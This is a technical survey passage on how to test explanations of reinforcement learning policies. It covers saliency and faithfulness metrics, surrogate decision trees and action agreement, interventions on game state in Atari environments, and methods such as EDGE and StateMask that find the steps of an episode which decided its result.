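For GradCAM, ROAR almost exactly reversed the correct order, while F-Fidelity came much closer to it. However, detecting added noise is easier than choosing between two serious explanations. F-Fidelity also still scores a fine-tuned copy of the model. For example, if a car uses only sensor 1 but its copy learns to brake with either sensor hidden, the copy has learned to use sensor 2 as well, and the test no longer reflects the original car.

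*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the model itself, rather than a copy, to accept hidden words, so the tested model is also the one in use. The fine-tuning did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. A developer could do the same for a new policy, but it wouldn't help explain one already in service.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a newer option, which generates a new version of the input without the marked content and compares the result with random deletions of the same size. This needs no change to the model, but what counts as a plausible input then depends on the generator. In the braking policy, a realistic generator would have to restore sensor 1 or change sensor 2 as well.

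### Whether the scores are consistent

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used methods from psychological testing to check the scores themselves. They ranked several explainers on each image, treating the image as a rater, and checked whether the rankings agreed across images. The classifier they used labelled small photographs with 86% accuracy. They compared four explainers and an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the classifier.

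Krippendorff's α measures how well the rankings of the explainers agree across images. It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value for any score was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. An explainer with the best average may therefore do poorly on the next image. The same risk applies to a policy's next state, which matters if someone wants to explain one particular crash.

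The order of removal also reversed the ranking. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, two explainers that track positive and negative influences did best. When they removed the least important first, the edge detector was among the best, although it uses no information about the classifier. Edge detectors give low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and filling those areas with an average colour does little damage.

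Results for single images were no more consistent. A good map should give a large drop under the first removal order and a small one under the second, but across images the two drops tended to rise together, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. Some images may lose their classification easily, whichever pixels the tester removes.

Tomsett and colleagues studied one classifier, so their figures don't apply to Atari agents. They recommend using several scores and repeating the reliability checks for each new model. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of the checks, also points out that a score can be consistent and still be wrong. Testing whether a score is right requires a model whose workings are known beforehand.

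### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that some conflicts would remain even if every measurement were perfect. They split a faithfulness criterion into three choices: the altered inputs to compare with the original, an *assessment rule* that defines a favourable response from the model, and an *aggregation rule* that combines the results. They describe eight existing criteria in this way, including these:

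| Criterion | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | The score changes by the predicted amount | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | The score is high | Mean |
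| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Larger drops go with larger attributions | Correlation |

A four-feature example shows why the choice of which features to remove matters. The model's score is 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these single removals, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

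| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion prefers a different attribution for the same decision. The example needs no measurement error and no abnormal inputs.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement. An explanation should make a correct claim about the model, but a list of important features doesn't specify what that claim is. The list could mean that the decision depends on these features, or that they are enough to produce it. An attribution can also be meant to predict how much each removal changes the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists another criterion, that the attributions add up to the difference between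 the score and a reference score. Shapley values meet this criterion by design.

Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice between such claims. Their main example is the notice of the principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. This selection is hard to defend if the notice should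 help applicants find errors that matter.

For the braking policy, too, an engineer who wants to know whether the car could do without sensor 2 needs a sufficiency test. An investigator who asks whether a faulty sensor 1 would have prevented braking needs to set that sensor to its faulty reading and test the policy on the conflicting readings that result. The purpose of the test can therefore determine the replacement value as well as the formula.

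A developer could abuse this freedom by looking at the scores first and then picking a purpose that favours a particular explainer. Stating the purpose before the test would prevent this. The framework also covers only tests that query a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR.

Huber and colleagues hope for more general metrics, which would make it easier to compare explainers and tune their settings. The ROAD results give some support for this, since a better way of filling in removed inputs raised the agreement between the two orders of removal from almost nothing to 0.58. But a single metric would still rank one of the three attributions in Shanklin and colleagues' example above the others, even though each is the best answer to a different question.

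## Agreement between a policy and a simpler copy

Engineers can test a surrogate without removing any inputs by giving it and the policy the same ordinary states and counting how often the two choose the same action. The count is easy to compute and read. Papers often present it as evidence that the surrogate is faithful, although a surrogate can match the policy in 99% of states and still fail at the task. It can also match the policy in every state of normal operation but follow a different rule.

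### Training and scoring a surrogate

Training a surrogate takes three steps:

1. Run an agent in the environment and record the states it reaches.
2. Query the policy for its action in each state.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, that predicts the action from the state.

*Action agreement* is the share of test states in which the surrogate π̂ and the policy π choose the same action:

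agreement = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

The sum runs over the test states S, and the bracket is 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Exact matches are rare when actions are continuous, such as motor forces. For such tasks, *ORCAID* (2026), a method that turns policies into rules, uses the mean squared difference between the two actions instead.

Agreement treats all mistakes alike, although some cost far more than others. Kohler and colleagues describe a weight for training surrogates that reflects how much return is at stake in a state:

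w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

This is the difference between the value of the state under the policy and the Q-value of the worst available action. The same weight turns agreement into a *cost-weighted agreement*:

weighted agreement = Σ w(s) · 1[π̂(s) = π(s)] / Σ w(s)

The *gap in return* is the policy's average return minus the surrogate's. To measure it, the tester has to let the surrogate act for whole episodes.

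Suppose a record of normal driving contains 100 states for the braking policy. Braking unnecessarily reduces the return by 0.1, and failing to brake for an obstacle at high speed reduces it by 10.

| State (x1, x2, x3) | Times recorded | Policy's action | Loss from the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 50 | no braking | 0.1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 40 | no braking | 0.1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 6 | no braking | 0.1 |
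| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | brake | 10 |

The weights add up to 96 × 0.1 + 4 × 10 = 49.6. Three simple rules get these scores:

| Surrogate | Agreement | Weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 96% | 19% |
| Brake at high speed | 60% | 92% |
| Brake if sensor 1 flags an obstacle and the speed is high | 100% | 100% |

Plain agreement prefers the car that never brakes to the one that brakes too often, while weighted agreement reverses the order.

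When there are more than two actions, the weight can overstate a mistake because it always uses the loss from the worst action. For the agent from the first section, whose 15-step route is worth 0.86, a detour would lower the return by 0.02 and a move that ends the episode would lower it by 0.86. If the surrogate takes the detour, the weighted score still counts a mistake of 0.86. A tester who has the Q-values can avoid this by averaging the actual loss, V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)). But both scores leave out the surrogate's later mistakes, which only the gap in return includes, because Q-values are calculated as if the original policy takes over again after one wrong action.

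### Whose states the surrogate learns from

In the first training step, either the policy or the surrogate can control the agent. The three common methods differ in this choice and in how they weight the states. In all three, the policy supplies the correct actions.

| Method | Who controls the agent while states are recorded | Weight of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The policy | Equal |
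| DAgger | The policy in the first round, then the latest surrogate | Equal |
| Q-DAgger | As in DAgger | V(s) − min_a Q(s, a) |

In behaviour cloning, the surrogate learns only from states that the policy visits. If a surrogate that drives a car drifts towards the edge of the road, it may reach positions that the policy never reached, and its training includes no examples of steering back from them.

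*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to deal with this problem. After each round, the method adds the newly visited states to the earlier ones and fits a new surrogate to all of them. The policy can also choose some of the actions in early rounds, because a poor first surrogate may visit states that later ones won't.

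Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and data, at least one surrogate's error on the states it visits itself will be close to the error of the best surrogate of the same type on all the states collected. That error may still be large if the type is too simple for the policy, such as a tree with four tests for a difficult game.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama proposed Q-DAgger in 2018 as part of VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees from policies. When training the tree, Q-DAgger gives more weight to states where a wrong action could greatly reduce future reward. It requires Q-values, which some common training algorithms don't produce, and a finite set of actions.

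Kohler and colleagues compared the methods while producing their roughly 40,000 simple policies. Each method learned from a total of 50,000 or 100,000 recorded states. They scored the surrogates by return, on a scale from a random agent's return to the original network's. DAgger beat behaviour cloning on classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and on simulated robots. On the Atari games, where they did not run behaviour cloning, Q-DAgger beat DAgger. The surrogates almost always matched the networks on classic control, but on average they fell short on the robots and the Atari games.

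Kohler and colleagues think DAgger's advantage probably comes from training on the states the surrogate itself visits. Their comparison measures return, averaged over all types and sizes of surrogate, so it doesn't show that surrogates trained with DAgger describe the networks more faithfully. A small tree trained with DAgger may even agree less with the policy on the states the policy visits, because it has to use some of its few tests on states that only the tree visits.

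Anyone reporting an agreement score should therefore state whether the policy or the tree reached the states it was measured on. Someone who wants to know why a deployed policy acts as it does should measure agreement on the states the policy reaches, but someone who plans to replace the policy with the tree needs to know how the tree acts in the states it will reach on its own.

### How errors add up over an episode

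If a surrogate agrees with the policy in 99% of states and its errors are independent, it will deviate from the policy at least once in about 63% of 100-step episodes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

The damage depends on whether the agent can recover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a formula for a surrogate that never recovers from its first error. If ε is the error rate and H the number of steps, the expected number of lost steps is

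Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

Each term is the chance that the first error happens at a given step, multiplied by the number of steps left. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the sum is about 37, so a surrogate with 99% agreement loses more than a third of the episode on average.

The worst case is worse still. Ross and colleagues restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier for a policy and a surrogate acting for T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the surrogate's error rate on the policy's states is ε, then

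surrogate's total cost ≤ policy's total cost + T²ε

With T = 100 steps and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100, the largest cost an episode can have. At this episode length, 99% agreement guarantees nothing about performance.

For example, a robot might have to step onto a bridge and then walk straight ahead for 99 steps. A surrogate that gets only the first action wrong agrees with the policy in 99 of the 100 states on the policy's route, but the robot falls off immediately and loses the whole episode. A surrogate with 99.9% agreement could make this mistake in one episode out of ten, losing an average of 10 steps per episode.

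The guarantee is stronger if the tester measures the error rate on the states the surrogate itself visits. The extra cost is then at most u·T·ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the policy takes over afterwards. For a car that loses at most two steps steering back into its lane, the bound is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2. But when one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, as on the bridge, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, even methods that can query the policy during training, such as DAgger, do no better than behaviour cloning.

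These calculations describe possible rather than typical outcomes. Errors are rarely independent in practice, because successive states resemble each other and a surrogate that is wrong in one is often wrong in the next. All the errors in a test could come from a single rare situation, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the road. Most episodes would then go perfectly and a few very badly.

### Other ways that agreement misleads

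Agreement can be high just because the policy nearly always does the same thing. In Flappy Bird, the player has to flap now and then to keep a bird in the air. If the policy chooses "do nothing" ten times as often as "flap", the rule "never flap" agrees with it in 10 of 11 states, or 91%, even though the bird falls to the ground under that rule. Reporting agreement separately for each action would reveal the problem, because the rule agrees with the policy in 100% of the "do nothing" states and 0% of the "flap" states.

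Comparing actions one state at a time also misses how they change from one step to the next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a decision tree to a network that balances a pole by pushing a cart with varying force. On a fixed set of recorded states, the tree's forces closely tracked the network's. But when each controlled the cart, the network's force changed smoothly while the tree's switched rapidly between a few fixed levels.

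For this reason, *DreamTest* (2026) measures the course of whole episodes as well as single actions. It simulates episodes with a learned model of both the agent and its environment to find situations in which the agent is likely to fail. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in the agent's actions on a parking task and 64% on DonkeyCar, where the agent drives from camera images. Yet the lengths of simulated and real episodes correlated more strongly on DonkeyCar (a rank correlation of 0.82, against 0.74 for parking). The model also has to predict how the environment responds, so errors in predicted actions aren't the only source of mismatch between simulated and real episodes. The model was accurate enough to rank situations by risk, which is less demanding than explaining individual decisions.

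Low agreement can be harmless. In a game where the fire button has no effect, "left" and "left with fire" are equally good, so a surrogate that always picks whichever of the two the policy doesn't has 0% agreement on left turns but loses no return. These disagreements don't matter to an engineer who wants to replace the policy, but they do matter to someone who wants to know when the policy presses the button.

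### Recent practice: SILVER and ReShap

Two recent papers that use these scores extend SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao that builds simple policies from Shapley values but handles only tasks with two actions. The earlier paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), applies the idea to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. A network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers. The method computes Shapley values for these numbers in many states and groups the results into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it then picks a state on the boundary between them and checks which action the policy would take there.

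Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, which form 36 pairs, so the surrogates learn from only 36 states. RoadRunner has 18 actions, which give 153 states. Qian and Zhao fitted decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to these states and scored them with the action agreement formula, which they call *fidelity*. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with the policy in 82.9% of states but performed poorly. In RoadRunner, a tree agreed in only 54.7% of states but outperformed the policy it was copying. Qian and Zhao conclude that fidelity does not reflect how well a surrogate does the task.

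Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, dropped the boundary states and trained on every state that the policy visited in 1,000 episodes. In the terms used above, this is behaviour cloning. They added LunarLander and used networks trained with three common reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. The table gives the surrogate's return as a percentage of the policy's:

| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
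|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The table leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because those policies took the same action in every state. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with no tests matches it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative.

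Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds the result. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the policy fires the left engine in half of the states near a given point and the right engine in the other half, the regression predicts 2 and fires the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate score for each action.

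For a DQN policy on LunarLander, the surrogate that agreed with the policy more often obtained a lower return. The tree agreed in 78.0% of states and obtained 45.6% of the policy's return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and obtained 198.4% of the policy's return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one.

Judging a surrogate by its return makes sense if it will replace the policy, but return is a poor measure of faithfulness. A surrogate that gets twice the policy's return must be acting differently in ways that matter, so its equations can't explain why the policy does so much worse. A copy that outperforms the policy can still reveal a weakness in it. *ORCAID* takes rules extracted from a policy, applies them to related situations such as mirror images, and checks whether return goes up. If it does, the policy was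 handling those situations badly.

Percentages of return also depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose a weak LunarLander policy scores 20, its surrogate 10 and a random agent −180. The surrogate gets 50% of the policy's return. Kohler and colleagues instead set the random agent's score to 0% and the policy's to 100%, which puts the surrogate at 190/200 = 95%. This difference may partly explain the extreme values for LunarLander, since DQN and A2C were the weaker agents there.

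Both papers also include a study with people. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, showed them states from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and asked them to work out which action the tree would output. The researchers recorded the participants' answers and response times, and after four trials asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

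In one example, feature 12 is 8,494, which is below 14,173, so the path through the tree goes left. Feature 4 is 531, below 2,305, so the path goes left again. Feature 2 is 5,753, below 6,695, so the action is number 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can find this action without knowing what the features mean, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. The study tests whether people can follow the surrogate, not whether the surrogate is faithful, because a tree with random thresholds would be just as easy to follow.

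To test what people learn about the policy, the researchers would have to ask them to predict the *network's* action, including in states where the tree gets it wrong. If a tree has 78% agreement with the network, a person who follows the tree perfectly will predict the network's action 78% of the time.

*ReShap* describes a similar study with 50 participants, but its questions don't seem to fit its tree. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the tree path in the paper's worked example tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less. The questions match the tree from the earlier paper, so the study may provide little evidence about the trees that *ReShap* produces.

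### Perfect agreement with the wrong rule

A surrogate can agree with the policy in every state where the two are compared and still misdescribe it. The rule "brake if sensor 1 flags an obstacle and the speed is high" matches the braking policy throughout normal driving but fails in state (0, 1, 1), where only sensor 2 flags the obstacle.

More driving data would not reveal the error, because the sensors give matching readings however the car behaves. DAgger's surrogate therefore never reaches (0, 1, 1) either. Weighted agreement is 100%, and the gap in return is zero.

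The method for fitting trees can make this problem worse. On any record of normal driving, a test of sensor 1 splits the states exactly as a test of sensor 2 does, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Once the tree tests one sensor, testing the other doesn't improve any predictions, and a preference for small trees will exclude it. In this case, sparsity favours an incorrect tree with two tests over the correct tree, which needs three.

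The Shapley values in *ReShap* and the earlier paper can't answer the question either. Both papers fill in a missing feature with values that occur alongside the known ones, so if one sensor's reading is missing, the other's is enough to recover it. The two sensors therefore get equal credit even if the policy ignores one of them. *ReShap* calls its surrogates "behaviorally consistent" with the policy, and agreement on recorded states can't establish more than that.

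The engineer can reject the rule for sensor 1 with a single query, by feeding (0, 1, 1) to the policy and seeing that it brakes. In a system with many inputs, though, an engineer has to suspect a particular confusion before choosing a state that exposes it.

Checking all eight states would show everything the policy does, but not how the network computes it. The network described earlier computes max(x1, x2) as x1 + max(0, x2 − x1). Another network could compute it as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2) and give the same score in every state. The two behave differently only when someone switches off the hidden unit, which computes the second term. The first network then ignores sensor 2, and the second ignores sensor 1.

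## Tests that change the game or the course of an episode

People usually explain a policy in terms of objects and goals, as in "the Breakout agent aims at the tunnel" or "the car brakes because there is an obstacle". Such an explanation implies predictions about other situations, such as what the agent will do if the tunnel is in a different place. To test that prediction, an experimenter has to move the tunnel in the game itself, let the game draw the new frame, and see how the agent responds. Hiding pixels or resetting sensors doesn't create the new situation. Other tests change only the agent's actions partway through an episode, to find out which moments decided the result.

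### Changing the game's state instead of its pixels

If blurring the tunnel in a Breakout frame changes the network's output, the blurred pixels matter, but they could matter for several reasons. The agent may be aiming at the tunnel, or it may respond to anything unusual in that part of the screen. The game could also never draw the blurred frame.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, describe the chain of causes involved. The game keeps a state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks. A drawing function turns that state into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into an action. Saliency methods alter the pixels after the drawing function has done its work, so the state stays as it was. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

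| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | Adding noise to the frame |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | Mirroring the wall of bricks |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | Moving the player to a new position |

In research on causality, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that is meant to change one thing but also changes something else that matters. Whether an intervention is semantics-preserving or fat-hand depends on the claim being tested. For example, shifting the bricks to the left keeps the tunnel in the wall but changes the tunnel's distance from the paddle. That is harmless when testing the claim "the agent recognises tunnels", but not when testing "the agent recognises tunnels near its paddle".

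In the braking policy, removing the obstacle from the road changes the state from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1), which occurs in normal driving, and the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The obstacle therefore made the car brake, but this test can't show which sensor the network relies on.

### How researchers had used saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map and found that 11 of them used the maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted regions to be the agent's focus. In 40, they also suggested what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three of the claims had more direct experimental evidence.

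Some claims could not be tested as stated. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. An experiment could disprove this only if someone first specified how the misunderstanding would show in the agent's behaviour.

The three claims tested by experiment have better evidence. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent left the pellet and made the same moves as before. Their Space Invaders agent always shot from the left, which worked against ships arranged in a triangle. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran the agent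 several times, and it died mostly from suffocation, not collisions.

Atrey and colleagues recommend making claims testable by stating them in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The claim about the tunnel becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it".

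### Three tests in Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets experimenters edit the game state. They trained agents with the A2C algorithm and made three kinds of saliency map, based on blurring, masking whole objects, and gradients.

The first test shifted the Breakout bricks sideways while preserving the tunnel through them. The saliency was expected to move with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so a further test also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The saliency evidently depended on the tunnel's location, so it was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

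The second test used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
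- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They recorded 50 runs of 1,000 steps for each version. The agent collected less reward, typically because it died early, and the size of the drop varied by version. Yet the saliency of the display changed over time almost as it did in the unaltered game. For the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

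Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but they list p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values correspond to 1,000 independent observations, and successive steps of a game are far from independent. The size of the correlations is more informative, and even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

The saliency maps correctly showed that the agent's play depended on the displayed score, but they did not show how it used the score or which changes would harm its play most. Like blacking out pixels, the test also shows the agent something that never occurs in normal play, in this case a score that starts at 3,000 and counts down. The agent may therefore have failed because the display was abnormal, not because it had lost information it relied on.

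For the third test, Atrey and colleagues had noticed that Amidar's enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. They measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer and farther away. They report no meaningful relationship in either case. Their detailed results are less uniform:

| Type of map | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation when enemies were moved |
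|---|---|---|
| Blurring | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 |

A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient. In ordinary play, the blurring maps showed a weak negative correlation for all five enemies, but it mostly disappeared when the experimenters controlled the distance. Something else that varies with distance, such as the enemy's position on the board, may have produced it. This result supports intervening more strongly than finding no correlation at all would have, because someone who only watched the game would have found support for the claim.

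Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm, and they assume that an agent that has learned a concept will show similar saliency wherever the concept appears. But an agent might recognise tunnels only where it usually digs them, in which case a narrower claim could be true even though the general one is false. Recording where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel has moved would test the claim without this assumption, as the extra pellet did in Ms. Pac-Man. The Crafter benchmark by Kim and colleagues takes the same approach, editing the game's state to test written claims about behaviour.

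### Which steps decided the result

Someone investigating a lost game may first want to know when the agent lost it. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions, then takes each step's importance from the weights in that model's last layer. In the basic version, each step number has one fixed weight, so step 60 gets the same importance in every episode.

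*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a *mask network* that, at each step, either lets the policy act or replaces its action with a different, randomly chosen one. Training keeps the agent's return as close as possible to the original, and an additional term can reward the network for replacing actions more often. The steps at which the network lets the policy act count as critical.

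A method that learns from recorded episodes can't evaluate states missing from the recordings, as Cheng and colleagues point out in their 2025 survey. This applies to EDGE and to *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023), which predicts returns from video. StateMask avoids this limit, but the agent has to act randomly during training, which requires a simulator if mistakes are dangerous.

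Both papers use the same test of the named steps:

1. Take the K steps of an episode that the explanation ranks highest, and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Take random actions until the run ends.
4. Let the policy finish the episode, and compare the final reward with the original one.

If the run has l of the episode's T steps and the reward changes by d, Guo and colleagues define the score as

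log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

where d_max is the largest possible change. A lower score is better. Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign, so in their paper a higher score is better.

Suppose a car has to brake at step 60 of a 100-step episode, and a crash causes the largest possible loss. If the random action at step 60 is anything other than braking, an explanation that names only that step scores log(0.01) − log(1) = −4.6 with natural logarithms, while one that names steps 56 to 65 scores log(0.1) − log(1) = −2.3. Lower scores are better, so explanations that identify the decisive moment precisely do better on this test.

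The score leaves out every named step outside the longest run. In Pong, the agent has to return the ball several times, so the critical steps come in separate groups, and the test covers only one of them. Guo and colleagues list this as something to improve. The formula also has no finite value when the reward doesn't change, which can easily happen in games that end only in a win or a loss. It uses only the size of the change, so a random action that turns a loss into a win counts as much as one that does the reverse.

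EDGE scored best in its own comparison, and StateMask scored best in a later comparison of ten games. StateMask has an advantage in this test because it learns which steps matter by taking random actions, which the test also uses.

Cheng and colleagues also checked that the mask network preserved the agent's return. Across the ten games, the average difference was 5.2% and the largest was 15.0%, in the card game DouDizhu. These figures mean little unless we know the share of steps at which the network overrode the agent, because a network that never overrides the agent preserves the return. The weight on the term that rewards overriding was zero in five of the games, including CartPole, where the difference was 0.0%.

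Another experiment shows the differences between methods more clearly. Cheng and colleagues replaced the policy's actions with random ones at the steps each method ranked highest, and measured how far the agent's win rate fell. They included a method that ranks steps by the state's value and another, LazyMDP, that ranks them by the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average. The table shows the fall in percentage points.

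| Game | Share of steps | EDGE | State value | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong | 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| StarCraft II | 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| StarCraft II | 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

In Pong, changing the actions in the 10% of states with the highest value did almost no harm. A state can have a high value because the agent has practically won the point already, so its next moves hardly matter. In StarCraft II, all four methods tie when the actions in 30% of states are changed, probably because the agent then loses every game. Even at 10% the methods are hard to rank, because results for EDGE and LazyMDP varied by about 14 points between runs. Without results for randomly chosen steps,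 it is also unclear whether any of the methods found steps that matter more than others, or whether many random actions would hurt the agent wherever they occurred.

The set-up also has a large effect on the results. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a simulated runner has to get past a blocker. When Guo and colleagues attacked the runner at 30 steps chosen by EDGE, its win rate fell by 35 points. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, EDGE's choices lowered the win rate by no more than 12 points.

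### What a drop in return establishes

If replacing the agent's action at a step with random ones lowers the return, that action mattered to the outcome, but the drop doesn't show why the policy chose it. For example, overriding the brake causes the same crash in all three networks compared earlier, even though they combine the sensors in different ways.

The drop also depends on how easily the agent can recover from a random action. For a robot on a narrow bridge, any random action may end the episode, so every step appears critical even if the policy only walks straight ahead. When the agent has time to recover, important steps can appear unimportant. If a car can brake at either of two successive steps and still stop safely, overriding one of them does no harm, but overriding both causes a crash. Both steps therefore appear unimportant when tested one at a time, as duplicate sensors do.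 Cheng and colleagues mention a related problem in which one random action helps the agent and another harms it, so the return stays the same and the mask network can treat both steps as unimportant.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the steps named as critical could help repair a policy. They replayed each lost game up to ten times with random actions at five successive critical steps, and stored the actions that led to a win for the agent to use when it later met a similar state. In Pong, this raised the win rate by 2.8 points with EDGE, while the other methods changed it by between −3.7 and +1.9 points. Such a gain shows that some losses were avoidable at those steps, which is useful even without an explanation of the original mistake.

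Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people which method identified the critical steps that best matched their intuition about a football-like game. For a nearly optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask, and for a weaker agent 59% did. This is evidence that people find StateMask's explanations plausible, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to the agent's policy.

### Action, prediction and performance

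A feature can affect a policy's action without affecting its return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe an agent at a junction where left and right lead to equally short routes. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign determines the turn but not the length of the route.

Beechey and colleagues therefore separate three things that an explanation can be about: the action chosen, the value predicted and the performance achieved. They compute Shapley values for each, which requires a rule for how the agent acts when it can't see some features. Let C be the set of known features. The rule averages the policy's action probabilities over the states that share those features:

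π_C(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) · π(a | s′)

Here p(s′ | s_C) is how often the policy is in state s′ when the features in C have their current values. The Shapley formula then uses one of three payoffs:

| Subject of the explanation | Payoff when only the features in C are known |
|---|---|
| Action | The probability π_C(a \| s) |
| Prediction | The average predicted value of the states that share those features |
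| Performance | The return if the agent follows π_C in state s and the full policy in other states |

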